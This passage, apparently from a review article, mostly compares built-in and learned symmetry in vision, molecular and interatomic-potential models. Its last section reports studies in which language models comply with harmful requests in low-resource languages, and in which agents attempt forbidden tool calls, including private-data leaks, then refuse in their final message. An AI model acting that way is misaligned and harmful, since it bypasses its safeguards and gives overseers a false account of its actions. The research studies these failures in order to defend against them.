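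Competition is even stronger when the training data show other classes in the missing pose. In the rotated-digit experiment, nine digits appeared upright and the tenth did not, so an upright picture was evidence against the tenth digit. Cooper and colleagues' networks had the same misleading evidence, since the only aeroplanes in the withheld orientations were those shown in every orientation, and the networks generalised only partly. Santos-Escriche and colleagues withheld large rotations from every class, so the angle gave no evidence about the class and there were no competing examples at the missing rotations.

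Architecture matters even when the data are the same. Santos-Escriche and colleagues gave the same point clouds to DeepSets, a network of nearly the same size that processes each point separately and then adds up the results. It handled scaling but had by far the lowest accuracy on the other transformations, and was little better than chance on larger shifts. Because DeepSets doesn't compare points before this sum, it cannot form the dot products that make rotation easy for a transformer. PointNet, which has extra modules that can learn to bring an object into a standard pose, was slightly more accurate than the transformer on rotations but slightly less accurate on larger shifts.

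Attention alone does not provide this advantage, because Perin and Deny's vision transformer failed on the missing digit pose. Its inputs were square patches of pixels. A 45-degree turn moves pixels between patches, which changes the dot product of two patches, so the vision transformer had no simple quantity that stayed fixed as the digit turned.

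## Built-in and learned symmetry compared as data and compute grow

Most of the networks in the experiments above were small and trained on modest datasets, so more data and computing power might fix their failures. Lippmann and Hamprecht link this idea to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general-purpose methods eventually overtake methods with built-in knowledge. Testing the idea requires training comparable models with and without a built-in symmetry at several scales. Few researchers have done this, and their results conflict.

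### Predicting collisions

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares two transformers on a physics problem. Each example shows several rigid objects at two moments as they fall and collide, and the model must predict where every corner of their surfaces will be a moment later. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, along with the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in the same way. One model was a standard transformer, and the other followed closely the same design but had equivariance to these transformations built in.

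They trained the models with budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and practically unlimited data. The cost of training is roughly proportional to ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed (here a token is one face of an object's surface). A larger model therefore has to train on fewer tokens. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the test loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

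and worked out the best split between N and D for each budget C. The lowest loss they could expect was 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

By these formulas, the standard transformer's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant model's at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹. This narrowing may not be real, because the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, and if the exponents were equal, the ratio would be the same at every scale. To match the equivariant model's loss, the standard transformer would need about 21 times as much compute at 10¹⁶ operations and nine times as much at 10¹⁹.

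These figures count nominal operations, calculated from the architecture, rather than running time. Two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant model used the processors less efficiently. A ninefold reduction in operations might therefore not shorten training. Brehmer and colleagues still prefer the nominal count because they consider it the best predictor of how long training would take with well-optimised software. They also note that the most compute they used was about a millionth of what the largest language models used at the time.

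Another experiment held compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of unique tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. The standard transformer fell further behind the equivariant transformer as the data shrank. Augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the same scenes thousands of times, with a new random transformation each time. When each scene came up only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer kept its lead.

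The advantage of built-in symmetry can grow with compute instead of staying at a constant ratio. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found this in models that predict forces between atoms, where built-in symmetry improved the scaling exponent.

### Counting the examples saved

*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* uses small neural networks to test the kernel theory's prediction that the data needed can fall by a factor of up to |G|. Its artificial task has an adjustable group. The inputs are points in a flat ring, where n "petals" with one label alternate with n gaps with the other, so a turn of 360/n degrees leaves every label unchanged. For values of n from 1 to 12, the study looks for the smallest training set, between 50 and 6,400 points, that gives 80% accuracy in at least three of five training runs.

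With 12 petals, an unconstrained network needed 6,400 points. A network that averaged its outputs over the 12 rotations needed 400, or 16 times fewer, where the theory predicts 12 times fewer. More petals make the task harder for every network, so the study compares this ratio across group sizes. The ratio grew roughly as n^1.28, where n is the group size, while the theory predicts that it grows as n.

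That exponent is very uncertain. Its 95% interval, allowing for differences between training runs, is −0.63 to 1.72, which includes no benefit. A rerun with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an even wider interval. In a replication, the invariant network needed 1,600 points instead of 400 for 12 petals.

The result for a misaligned symmetry is firmer. One control network averaged over the same number of rotations, but each turn was 0.7 times the correct angle. With 12 petals, each turn was 21 degrees instead of 30, and a single 21-degree turn changes the correct label of 60% of the points. This network's data requirement grew faster with n than the correctly aligned network's, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. Averaging alone therefore does not explain the benefit. The misaligned network also seemed to do worse than an unconstrained one, though the evidence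 for this is weaker.

The study also trained a network on all n rotated copies of each point and tested it on one copy at a time. This network never reached 80% accuracy with four or more petals. Also averaging the network's outputs over the rotations at test time made its results identical to those of the invariant network throughout training.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the "augmented" network averaged its outputs over the rotations before the loss was computed, as the invariant network does in training. Only the average had to be correct, not each output. Ordinary augmentation scores each copy separately, so the failure with one copy tells us little about it. The study does show how much a comparison can depend on the number of runs each method gets per test input. The invariant network also needs n runs per training example, so although it used n times fewer examples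 in this task, its total training compute was about the same.

### Quarter-turns of photographs

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) studied ordinary image classification on nine datasets with 3,300 to 262,000 training images each, including pets, aircraft, food and slides of human tissue. They compared a baseline ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version whose features come in four orientations, so that a quarter-turn of the picture only permutes them. This version's final classifier received either all four sets of features (an equivariant readout) or a summary that quarter-turns cannot change (an invariant readout).

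| Network | Mean accuracy, trained from scratch | Mean accuracy after ImageNet pretraining | Predictions unchanged by quarter-turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 57.3% | 84.5% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt with quarter-turn augmentation | 49.5% | not reported | 90% |
| Built-in symmetry, invariant readout | 62.5% | not reported | all, by design |
| Built-in symmetry, equivariant readout | 67.5% | 81.6% | 69% |

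When the networks trained from scratch, built-in invariance scored 13 points higher than augmentation, and augmentation scored almost eight points lower than using neither method. Augmentation still made the predictions much more stable. Hölzl and colleagues think that the rotated copies interfere with one another during training when a network's capacity is limited. The test pictures probably matter too, because they were not rotated, while the augmented network saw each training picture the right way up only about a quarter of the time. Augmentation lowered the score by 13 points on aircraft but by about one point or less on the three largest collections.

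The most accurate network was not invariant. Its classifier learned to weight the four orientations differently, and accuracy fell by 9.2 points when Hölzl and colleagues replaced the four sets of weights with their average. Most photographs have a usual way up, so orientation can help identify what they show.

The advantage of the equivariant readout over ConvNeXt shrank by about 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images. The fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images, just beyond the size of the largest collection. Dataset size predicted the gain better than the symmetry of the images did. The gain was 27.9 points on aircraft photographs, which have the strongest preferred orientation of the nine collections. It was only 1.9 points on tissue slides, which have no preferred orientation but were the largest collection. A similar comparison of two vision transformers showed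 an average gain of 10.5 points, with a less certain downward trend.

Pretraining both networks on ImageNet reversed the ranking. After further training on each collection, ConvNeXt was ahead on all nine, by an average of 2.8 points. Pretraining had helped ConvNeXt most on the collections where built-in symmetry had helped most, which suggests that pretraining and built-in symmetry partly substitute for each other. Model size may also have contributed. The networks had the same number of features, but because the equivariant network shared weights across orientations, it had 8 million weights and ConvNeXt had 50 million. Perhaps 8 million was too few to take full advantage of more than a million pretraining images.

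### When the model should know which way up an object is

In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) built point-cloud networks that differ mainly in how much symmetry they enforce. In one task, the networks labelled the parts of objects from ShapeNet, a collection in which all objects of a kind face the same way. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true parts, out of 100.

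| Network | Aligned objects | Randomly rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric under shifts only | 85.2 | 31.6 |
| Also under rotations, using distances only | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Also under rotations, using directions | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| The same, given the object's orientation | 85.4 | 85.4 |

Built-in rotation symmetry gave no advantage on aligned objects but was decisive on rotated ones. There, widening the unconstrained network until each pass through the data took about ten times as long hardly changed its score. The rotated objects were outside the training distribution, so this tests a network trained without rotations, not one trained with augmentation.

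The second row shows that an architecture can have the right symmetry and still be too restrictive. That network uses only the distances between points, and its layers cannot represent directions. In the last row, the network receives the object's orientation as an extra input that rotates with the object. This lets it use "up" and "front" while still treating all rotations alike, but someone has to supply the correct orientation at test time.

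Vadgama and colleagues also broke the symmetry by feeding in coordinates or velocities as plain numbers, which the network does not treat as directions. This improved the generation of new ShapeNet objects, which are supposed to come out aligned, but it can be risky in other tasks. In predicting human movement, the error was 4.73 with velocities given as plain numbers and 4.77 with velocities treated as directions. On rotated recordings, the error rose to 32.5 with plain numbers but was 4.78 with directions.

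The constraint clearly helped with small molecules, whose properties do not depend on orientation. With it, the error in predicting dipole moment was less than half that of the network with only shift symmetry, and longer training did not close the gap. Even here, adding plain coordinates slightly improved predictions of some other properties.

*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) takes a middle course between built-in and learned symmetry. It loosens the equivariance constraint during training, then gradually restores it, so that the finished network is exactly equivariant.

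### Generating molecules

A model can be nearly equivariant at each step of a process and still give different results at the end. In *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to remove noise from randomly rotated three-dimensional pictures of molecules. Its denoising was almost equivariant even when the network had 7 million weights instead of 111 million, or when it was trained on only 1% of the 1.1 million training molecules.

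They then used the networks to generate new molecules from a starting molecule, in 100 steps, and checked whether rotating the starting molecule changed the results. With the full network and all the data, 72% of the generated molecules were stable when the starting molecule was not rotated, and 71% when it was. With half the data, the figures were 75% and 70%, and other properties of the generated molecules also shifted. Small errors probably accumulate over the steps.

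The full network's internal representations of a molecule also differed considerably between orientations, although its outputs barely did. Nowara and colleagues suspect that the network learned redundant representations in parallel, as the augmented digit networks seem to have done, and that this is why it needs to be so large.

Their equivariant comparison model was consistent under rotation, but only 41% of its molecules were stable. This is weak evidence about equivariance in general, because the model had just 0.5 million weights. Training a larger version was impractical because each pass through the data already took 90 minutes, compared with two hours for a network 200 times its size.

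### Sources of the disagreement

The comparison depends partly on how exact the symmetry is in the data. Rotating a scene of colliding objects, along with the direction of gravity, gives an equally valid scene, whereas a rotated photograph is unlike the pictures in the test set. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that, for linear regression with an invariant target and more examples than dimensions, augmentation helps even when the inputs favour some orientations. In that case, averaging the outputs of a model trained without augmentation can make predictions worse, because the average includes predictions for orientations that were rare in its training data.

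Training length also matters. Brehmer and colleagues' augmented transformer caught up only after thousands of passes through the data, whereas Hölzl and colleagues stopped after at most 300. More data does not always favour learned symmetry. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe studies of models that first turn each part of the input to a standard pose. These models improved faster than augmented models as data grew, though the augmented models were sometimes more accurate when data were scarce.

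Model size affects both sides of the comparison. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) shows that a model with too little capacity can reach a lower loss by breaking a symmetry that holds exactly in its data. Some features are symmetric only as a set, like the three coordinates of a direction. A model with room for only two of them may do better by representing two, which breaks the symmetry, than by representing none. There is also no single fair size at which to compare architectures. In Brehmer and colleagues' fits, the best use of ten times the compute is to make the standard transformer twice as large and the equivariant one almost five times as large.

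The choice of score may cause the most confusion. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of a model's squared error that comes from its outputs varying between rotations. This share was 17% for the rotated 4 discussed earlier. In three molecular tasks, it fell to 2% or less in augmented models within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For one model, that held with only 500 training molecules. The share can rise again later, and in a protein model it ended at about 6% for one level of noise.

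Shen and colleagues' figure of about 2% is how much a developer would reduce the loss by averaging the outputs of the finished model. A model with the symmetry built in may also learn the rest of the task better from the same data, as Mei and colleagues proved for kernels. In the collision task, which differs from Shen and colleagues' task, the loss with built-in symmetry was roughly half the loss without it. A small invariance error is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the symmetry, but weak evidence that building it in would not have helped.

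Developers also have to weigh this benefit against speed. Shen and colleagues report that architectures with built-in rotational equivariance can be 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, so an unconstrained model may reach a lower loss in the same number of processor-hours. The speed difference is small for invariant outputs such as a molecule's energy, where built-in symmetry is less controversial. Speed also depends on the software. Hölzl and colleagues' equivariant network needed fewer operations than ConvNeXt but at first classified images at less than half its speed. It matched ConvNeXt's speed after they reorganised the computation.

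Several recent scientific models have followed AlphaFold 3 in relying on augmentation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues observe that these models are transformers and deal with a small set of symmetries, such as rotations, that transformers learn easily. The models' success is weaker evidence that augmentation works for shears, or for changes to an input that don't form a group.

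## Tests of learned symmetry in released vision and molecular models

Researchers can also take released models, built by others for practical use, and measure how well they respect a symmetry. This shows what current training practice produces, but the models differ in architecture, data, size and training all at once, so it is harder to tell which difference caused a result.

### Image classifiers

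Bouchacourt and colleagues compared a small convolutional network, ResNet18, with a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. They altered a picture, measured how far the network's internal representation moved, and compared this with the distance between the representations of two unrelated pictures. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and colour changes, left average invariance to zooming about the same, and reduced invariance to rotation and shear. This pattern matched the variation in the data, since pictures in the same ImageNet class differ mainly in appearance and seldom by a rotation.

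Training ResNet18 on randomly shifted images raised its accuracy from 63.5% to 69.1%, even though convolution is supposed to handle shifts already. Standard augmentation, which also rescales images, raised it to 70.1%.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, extended the comparison to 410 classifiers. They measured how quickly a classifier's output changes as a picture just begins to shift, turn or shear. This rate was lower for more accurate classifiers, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks did no better than transformers, even for shifts. A larger model, more data or a better training recipe reduced the rate more than an architectural fix designed to reduce it. One of the better recipes relied on blending training pictures, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

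They trace most of the remaining error to *aliasing*, the distortion that arises when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. If a row of pixels reads 1, 0, 1, 0 and a layer keeps every second value, the result is 1, 1. Shifting the row by one pixel changes the result to 0, 0. Convolutional networks and transformers both contain layers that cause aliasing, which helps explain why convolution gives so little advantage.

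Errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on tissue slides and retinal scans, which look very different from ImageNet images. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer, pretrained on ordinary images, on digits rotated to every angle. It misclassified 1.14% of test digits, within the range of 0.68% to 2.28% for networks with built-in rotation symmetry. However, accuracy is only a proxy for invariance, as Moskalev and colleagues showed with their digit networks.

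Newer image encoders show the same dependence on what photographs usually contain. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a widely used encoder, on labelling each region of a photograph. The test altered each picture, computed its features, moved them back to their original positions and passed them to a classifier trained on unaltered pictures. Overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 for unaltered pictures and 0.760 after a shift that wrapped pixels around to the opposite edge, but only 0.476 for upside-down pictures and 0.456 after a quarter-turn. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* compared DINOv2 with three other encoders and found that in all four, an image's features became less similar to those of its rotated copy as the angle increased, most steeply in DINOv2. These results are not necessarily faults, since orientation helped Hölzl and colleagues' networks classify photographs.

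### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

A molecule has no preferred orientation, so the case for built-in symmetry is much stronger in chemistry than in vision. In 2022 Gruver and colleagues listed AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, among the breakthroughs that came from building equivariance into a model. They expected explicit constraints to remain very valuable for molecules.

AlphaFold 3 then relaxed the strict symmetry constraints of its predecessor. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a notable example of the trend towards unconstrained models, whose developers hope for greater fitting power and faster computation. AlphaFold 3's success shows that a model can be very useful without guaranteed symmetry, but how closely it follows the symmetry has to be measured directly.

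### Sixty-four interatomic potentials

The largest such measurement is of *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions and types. Chemists use them in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations to simulate materials and molecules. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested 64 pretrained potentials in October 2026 on fourteen properties that the true energy must have. The tests need no quantum-mechanical data because the correct answer is known exactly. For instance, rotating a cluster of atoms must not change its energy.

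The rotation test used a cluster of 13 atoms, rotated in eight random ways, and measured two residuals: the change in predicted energy, and the difference between the forces predicted for the rotated cluster and the original predicted forces rotated in the same way. The test was repeated for ten elements, from lithium to sulphur, and the scores were averaged.

Each score has the form

S = exp(−d/λ),

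where d is the deviation from the exact answer and λ sets how strict the test is. A deviation equal to λ scores 1/e, or about 0.37. In the rotation test the tolerance is a thousandth of an electronvolt (1 meV) for the energy and 1 meV per ångström for the forces, and the two residuals are added after division by these tolerances.

The mirror test uses a small crystal and its inverted image, in which every atom moves to the opposite side of the centre. Inversion amounts to a reflection followed by a half-turn. It must leave the crystal's internal stress unchanged, and here the tolerance is 0.1% of the stress. These are the results for some of the models:

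| Potential | Rotation score | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 (medium) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.919 | 0.148 |
| UMA-S-1p1 | 0.654 | 0.182 |
| EquiformerV2-31M-OAM | 0.020 | 0.159 |
| ORB-v3 (conservative, inf) | 0.000 | 0.422 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 |

Most families with built-in rotation symmetry, including MACE, GRACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98. The PET, ORB and AllScaIP models, which have to learn the symmetry, scored close to 0. Numerical precision doesn't explain the difference, because only the MACE and DPA models could run in double precision and the NequIP models still scored 0.997 without it.

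The two EquiformerV2 models are exceptions to the split between architectures. They scored 0.02 and 0.05 although they are designed to be equivariant. Hänseroth and Dreßler do not explain why, but approximations inside the network may break the symmetry, as aliasing does in convolutional networks.

### What a score of zero means

Because the tolerance is so small, scores drop to zero long before the predictions become useless.

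| Combined residual, in units of the tolerance | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.0003, printed as 0.000 |
| 25 | about 10⁻¹¹, printed as 0.000 |

An energy residual of 8 meV for a 13-atom cluster is about 0.6 meV per atom. Readers cannot tell from the printed score whether a model has this residual or predicts forces that point in arbitrary directions.

Each overall score is the geometric mean of a model's separate scores, none of which counts as less than 10⁻¹². PET-OAM-XL has an overall score of 0.11, while the geometric mean of its other thirteen scores is about 0.76, so its rotation score must be close to the 10⁻¹² minimum. That implies a combined residual of at least about 24 for every element. The same calculation for the ORB model in the table gives an average of at least 11. These lower limits don't show how much of the residual lies in the forces.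 For scale, the most accurate of the potentials that Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned on a particular material had an average force error of 55 meV per ångström.

Domina and colleagues directly measured a PET model's rotational residual and compared it with the model's total error on test structures. The median ratio was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses, with forces and stresses predicted as separate outputs. By this measure, the failure to respect rotation was smaller than the model's other errors. The two studies used different PET models and different atoms. Small isolated clusters may also be unfamiliar to potentials trained mostly on crystals, and Gruver and colleagues' results suggest that learned symmetry weakens on unfamiliar inputs.

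Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend adding rotated copies of structures to the training data. PET models already train on randomly rotated structures, so they would need either more of these rotations or a different remedy.

### Mirror images

Some potentials have rotation symmetry built in but not mirror symmetry, because omitting it reduces computation. DPA-4-Pro is a clear example, scoring 0.994 on rotation and 0.035 on mirrors. In the test crystal, rotation symmetry alone makes two components of the stress zero, while a third is zero only because of mirror symmetry, so errors in the third component can be attributed specifically to mirror symmetry.

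Hänseroth and Dreßler report that models built the same way can either pass the test to within numerical precision or fail it. They conclude that large-scale pretraining can teach a model mirror symmetry but doesn't necessarily do so, and that the amount of data alone does not predict whether it will. They do not name the models they compare, so it is hard to check whether a difference in design contributed.

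These failures may also be small in absolute terms. If the mismatch were the same for all ten elements, PET-OAM-XL's score of 0.30 would correspond to a mismatch of 0.12% of the stress, and a smaller PET model's score of 0.03 would correspond to 0.35%. Averaging the predictions for a structure and its inverted image removes the mismatch but doubles the computation.

### The case for unconstrained potentials

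PET's developers had argued for learned symmetry before this test appeared. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (January 2026), Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a model would need to learn each symmetry. They assumed that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström, so the copies should be no further apart than that.

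- Rotations: an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can turn to any point on a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångströms. Covering it in patches of 0.1 by 0.1 takes about 20,000 copies.
- Shifts: moving a structure through a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide takes about a million copies, and the result would not carry over to positions outside the training range.
- Order of the atoms: 30 neighbours can be listed in 30! ways, or about 10³².
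- Inversion: one extra copy is enough.

This explains why "unconstrained" potentials usually still have invariance to shifts and atom order built in, and must learn only rotations and inversion from the data. The estimate for rotations is probably too high for large datasets, which already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. The low mirror scores show that a symmetry can be easy to learn in principle and still be missing from a finished model.

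Bigi and colleagues found that learning symmetry from data reduced accuracy little or not at all. They trained a PET model with 730 million weights and tested it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials. It scored 0.924 on the main classification measure, against 0.925 for eSEN, the best of the leading equivariant models, and it had the lowest error on a measure based on atomic vibrations. They averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations for this comparison, but report that this made a significant difference only to the predicted atomic positions.

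On SPICE, a collection of molecules, another PET model had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same. They also found that the trained PET model was fast for its accuracy. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the symmetry, as compute-matched experiments try to do.

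Developers can also combine rotated copies with an extra loss. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer this way in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*. A small second network predicts how the transformer's internal representation of a molecule should change when the molecule turns, and the loss penalises any difference between the predicted and actual change. After five passes through a million molecules, the force error was 255 meV per ångström, against 600 for the same transformer trained with rotated copies alone. With four million molecules, the two models predicted energy per atom about equally well, but the one with the extra loss still predicted forces better. Training was short, so the gap might narrow with longer runs.

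### How a potential learns the symmetry

Domina and colleagues followed a PET model through training by splitting its outputs into parts that behave differently under rotation. Each part has a number called its *angular order*. The part of order 0 stays the same, as an energy should, and the part of order 1 turns like an arrow, as a force should. Parts of higher order have more complicated patterns.

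Before training, the network's output was almost entirely invariant under rotation, and even the predicted forces hardly turned with the structure. After about 20 passes through the data, the vector component suddenly became dominant in the force output. The component of the stress with angular order 2 appeared only after about 200 passes. Energies were easier to learn because they should be invariant, and the network's output nearly was from the start.

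The same analysis found that this starting point makes some targets harder to learn. The team trained PET on 1,000 slightly distorted copies of one small molecule to predict a quantity that changes sign when the molecule is mirrored. PET's inputs are the distances and directions between atoms, and computing this quantity requires combining at least three directions. The error barely changed for about 120 passes through the training data, then fell steeply as the necessary parts appeared throughout the network.

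PET did worse on a target with angular order 8, taken from the distribution of electrons in a molecule. In 2,000 passes it learned nothing and ended up predicting zero. Its rotation error still fell, because zero is the same from every direction. It learned the target when the developers supplied input features with angular order up to 4 or 8. PET remained unconstrained, but it needed inputs from which it could easily construct the right kind of output. This agrees with Santos-Escriche and colleagues' finding that transformers learn the symmetries their operations already make easy.

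### Where a small residual matters

For many purposes, a small rotation error is harmless or easy for the user to handle. In simulations of moving atoms, the danger is a consistent bias in one direction. Bigi and colleagues recommend randomly rotating the whole structure at every time step, which prevents the bias from building up and adds almost no computation.

Residuals matter more when a calculation depends on exact symmetry. To find a stable crystal, a program moves the atoms and the walls of the repeating cell until the forces and stresses vanish. Titanium has a cubic arrangement that is unstable at low temperature. An exactly equivariant model predicts no force that would break the symmetry, so the crystal stays cubic. PET's residual stress broke the symmetry, and the crystal settled into a different arrangement. That can help someone looking for stable structures, but not someone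 who wants to study the cubic one.

Bigi and colleagues ran this kind of search on 256,963 crystals. Software detected the original symmetry in 70% of the results with a strict tolerance of 0.01 ångström and in 88% with a tolerance of 0.1 ångström, which means that many of the distortions were slight. For a version of PET that predicts forces directly, without deriving them from an energy, the figures were only 16% and 81%. An automated program that detects the wrong symmetry may calculate the crystal's vibrations along the wrong set of directions, although the overall distribution of vibration frequencies hardly changes. Hänseroth and Dreßler point to a related risk in long simulations where the cell can change shape. A stress that mirror symmetry forbids steadily twists the cell, and its angles slowly drift.

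In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, the group that develops PET also tested predictions of quantities that chemists can measure (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026). They predicted infrared and Raman spectra, which show how a molecule absorbs or scatters light, for 7,184 molecules. Average agreement with quantum-mechanical calculations was between 0.994 and 0.997 out of 1. They found larger problems in the fine detail of electron distributions. For angular orders 3 and 4, the rotation error was at least half as large as the remaining error, even in their biggest model. Averaging N independently trained networks reduced the rotation error roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so eight networks cut it to about a third.

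The predicted Raman spectrum of one fluorine-containing molecule scored between 0.80 and 0.99, depending on the molecule's orientation. Averaging over all orientations made the prediction consistent but brought it no closer to the reference. Abbott and colleagues think the prediction varied because the training data doesn't adequately cover this kind of chemistry. Domina and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that labels particle tracks in a neutrino detector. The labels that changed with orientation were mostly in places where the model was already unreliable. Users could therefore treat sensitivity to rotation as a warning that a particular prediction may be wrong, even when the average residual is small.

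Built-in symmetry does not protect a model against gaps in the data. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a MACE potential on 572 examples of one material, allowing all its weights to change. This version had the lowest force error of the three they fine-tuned, and it kept its rotation and mirror symmetry exactly. But it lost other properties that the original had learned in pretraining, such as three-atom interactions that fade with distance. When they used it to simulate a related sulphur crystal at 300 kelvin, the simulated temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation then failed.

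## Whether refusals and safe conduct hold in new formats and tasks

A language model can learn to refuse a harmful request in one format and still comply with it in another. *Jailbroken* (2023) called one cause *mismatched generalisation*: safety training covers less than pretraining, so a model can follow some kinds of prompt that it was never trained to refuse, and it answers them without taking safety into account. More recent studies measure the mismatch by keeping the request the same and changing the language or the means of acting.

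### Other languages

The broadest recent test covers ten widely used models in English and 78 languages with little training data. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, counted only the harmful requests that a model had handled safely in English, so a failure reflects the change of language rather than a general weakness. In the other languages, 21.9% to 44.4% of these requests produced an unsafe response, depending on the model. The failures clustered in certain language families, although faulty translation may explain part of this. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the same quantity in three ways, so the overall range is more reliable than any model's place in it.

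Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, asked whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages, or recognise them and answer anyway. They tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least-represented group. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in that last group, so most of the remaining refusals were still for harmful requests.

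Aziz and Koto's team averaged the models' internal activations separately over harmful and harmless prompts in the well-represented languages. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a prompt's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. In the least-represented languages, this score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but harmful prompts scored lower than in other languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. The models therefore encoded information about harmfulness that didn't lead them to refuse, like the vision-language model that failed on rotated characters even though its encoder registered the rotation. The team then recalibrated the threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and strengthened or weakened the signal accordingly. This widened the difference between harmful and harmless refusal rates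 from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

In some languages, a model's activations seem to carry only weak information about whether a prompt is harmful. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the refusal direction computed from English prompts cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts were also much harder to tell apart in Bashkir and Tajik, so changing the threshold for refusal would probably not be enough.

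Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. But some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages may come from models failing to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models responded to harmful requests when they made no tool call. Only 2.0% of these responses were harmful. But among the smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, refusals made up only 65.5% of these responses in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole, partly because the models often could not understand the request or answer in that language.

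### From chat to tool calls

An agent can do harm through a tool call without writing a harmful sentence. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models on 17,420 simulated runs in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Every model sometimes refused a request in its final message after it had already attempted the forbidden action. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of private data, but the models did not attempt fewer such calls.

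Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts, harmful and harmless, in matched sets of three: one for ordinary chat, one with tools available, and one with tools and more pressing wording. Fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden content, such as a missing approval. They then counted how many of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the matching tool version. For example, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on about 150 of those.

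| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe tool call | The same, with safety reminders | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% | 34% |

With more pressing wording, the share rose to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral but did not rise for the other three models. Most of the gap was therefore already present under ordinary wording. Neither a model's size nor its refusal rate in chat predicted how large the gap was.

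The comparison does not isolate the effect of having tools, because the tool prompts mentioned tools and the chat prompts did not. The models' tool calls were also never executed, and each test stopped after a single step.

### Why restoring the signal is not enough

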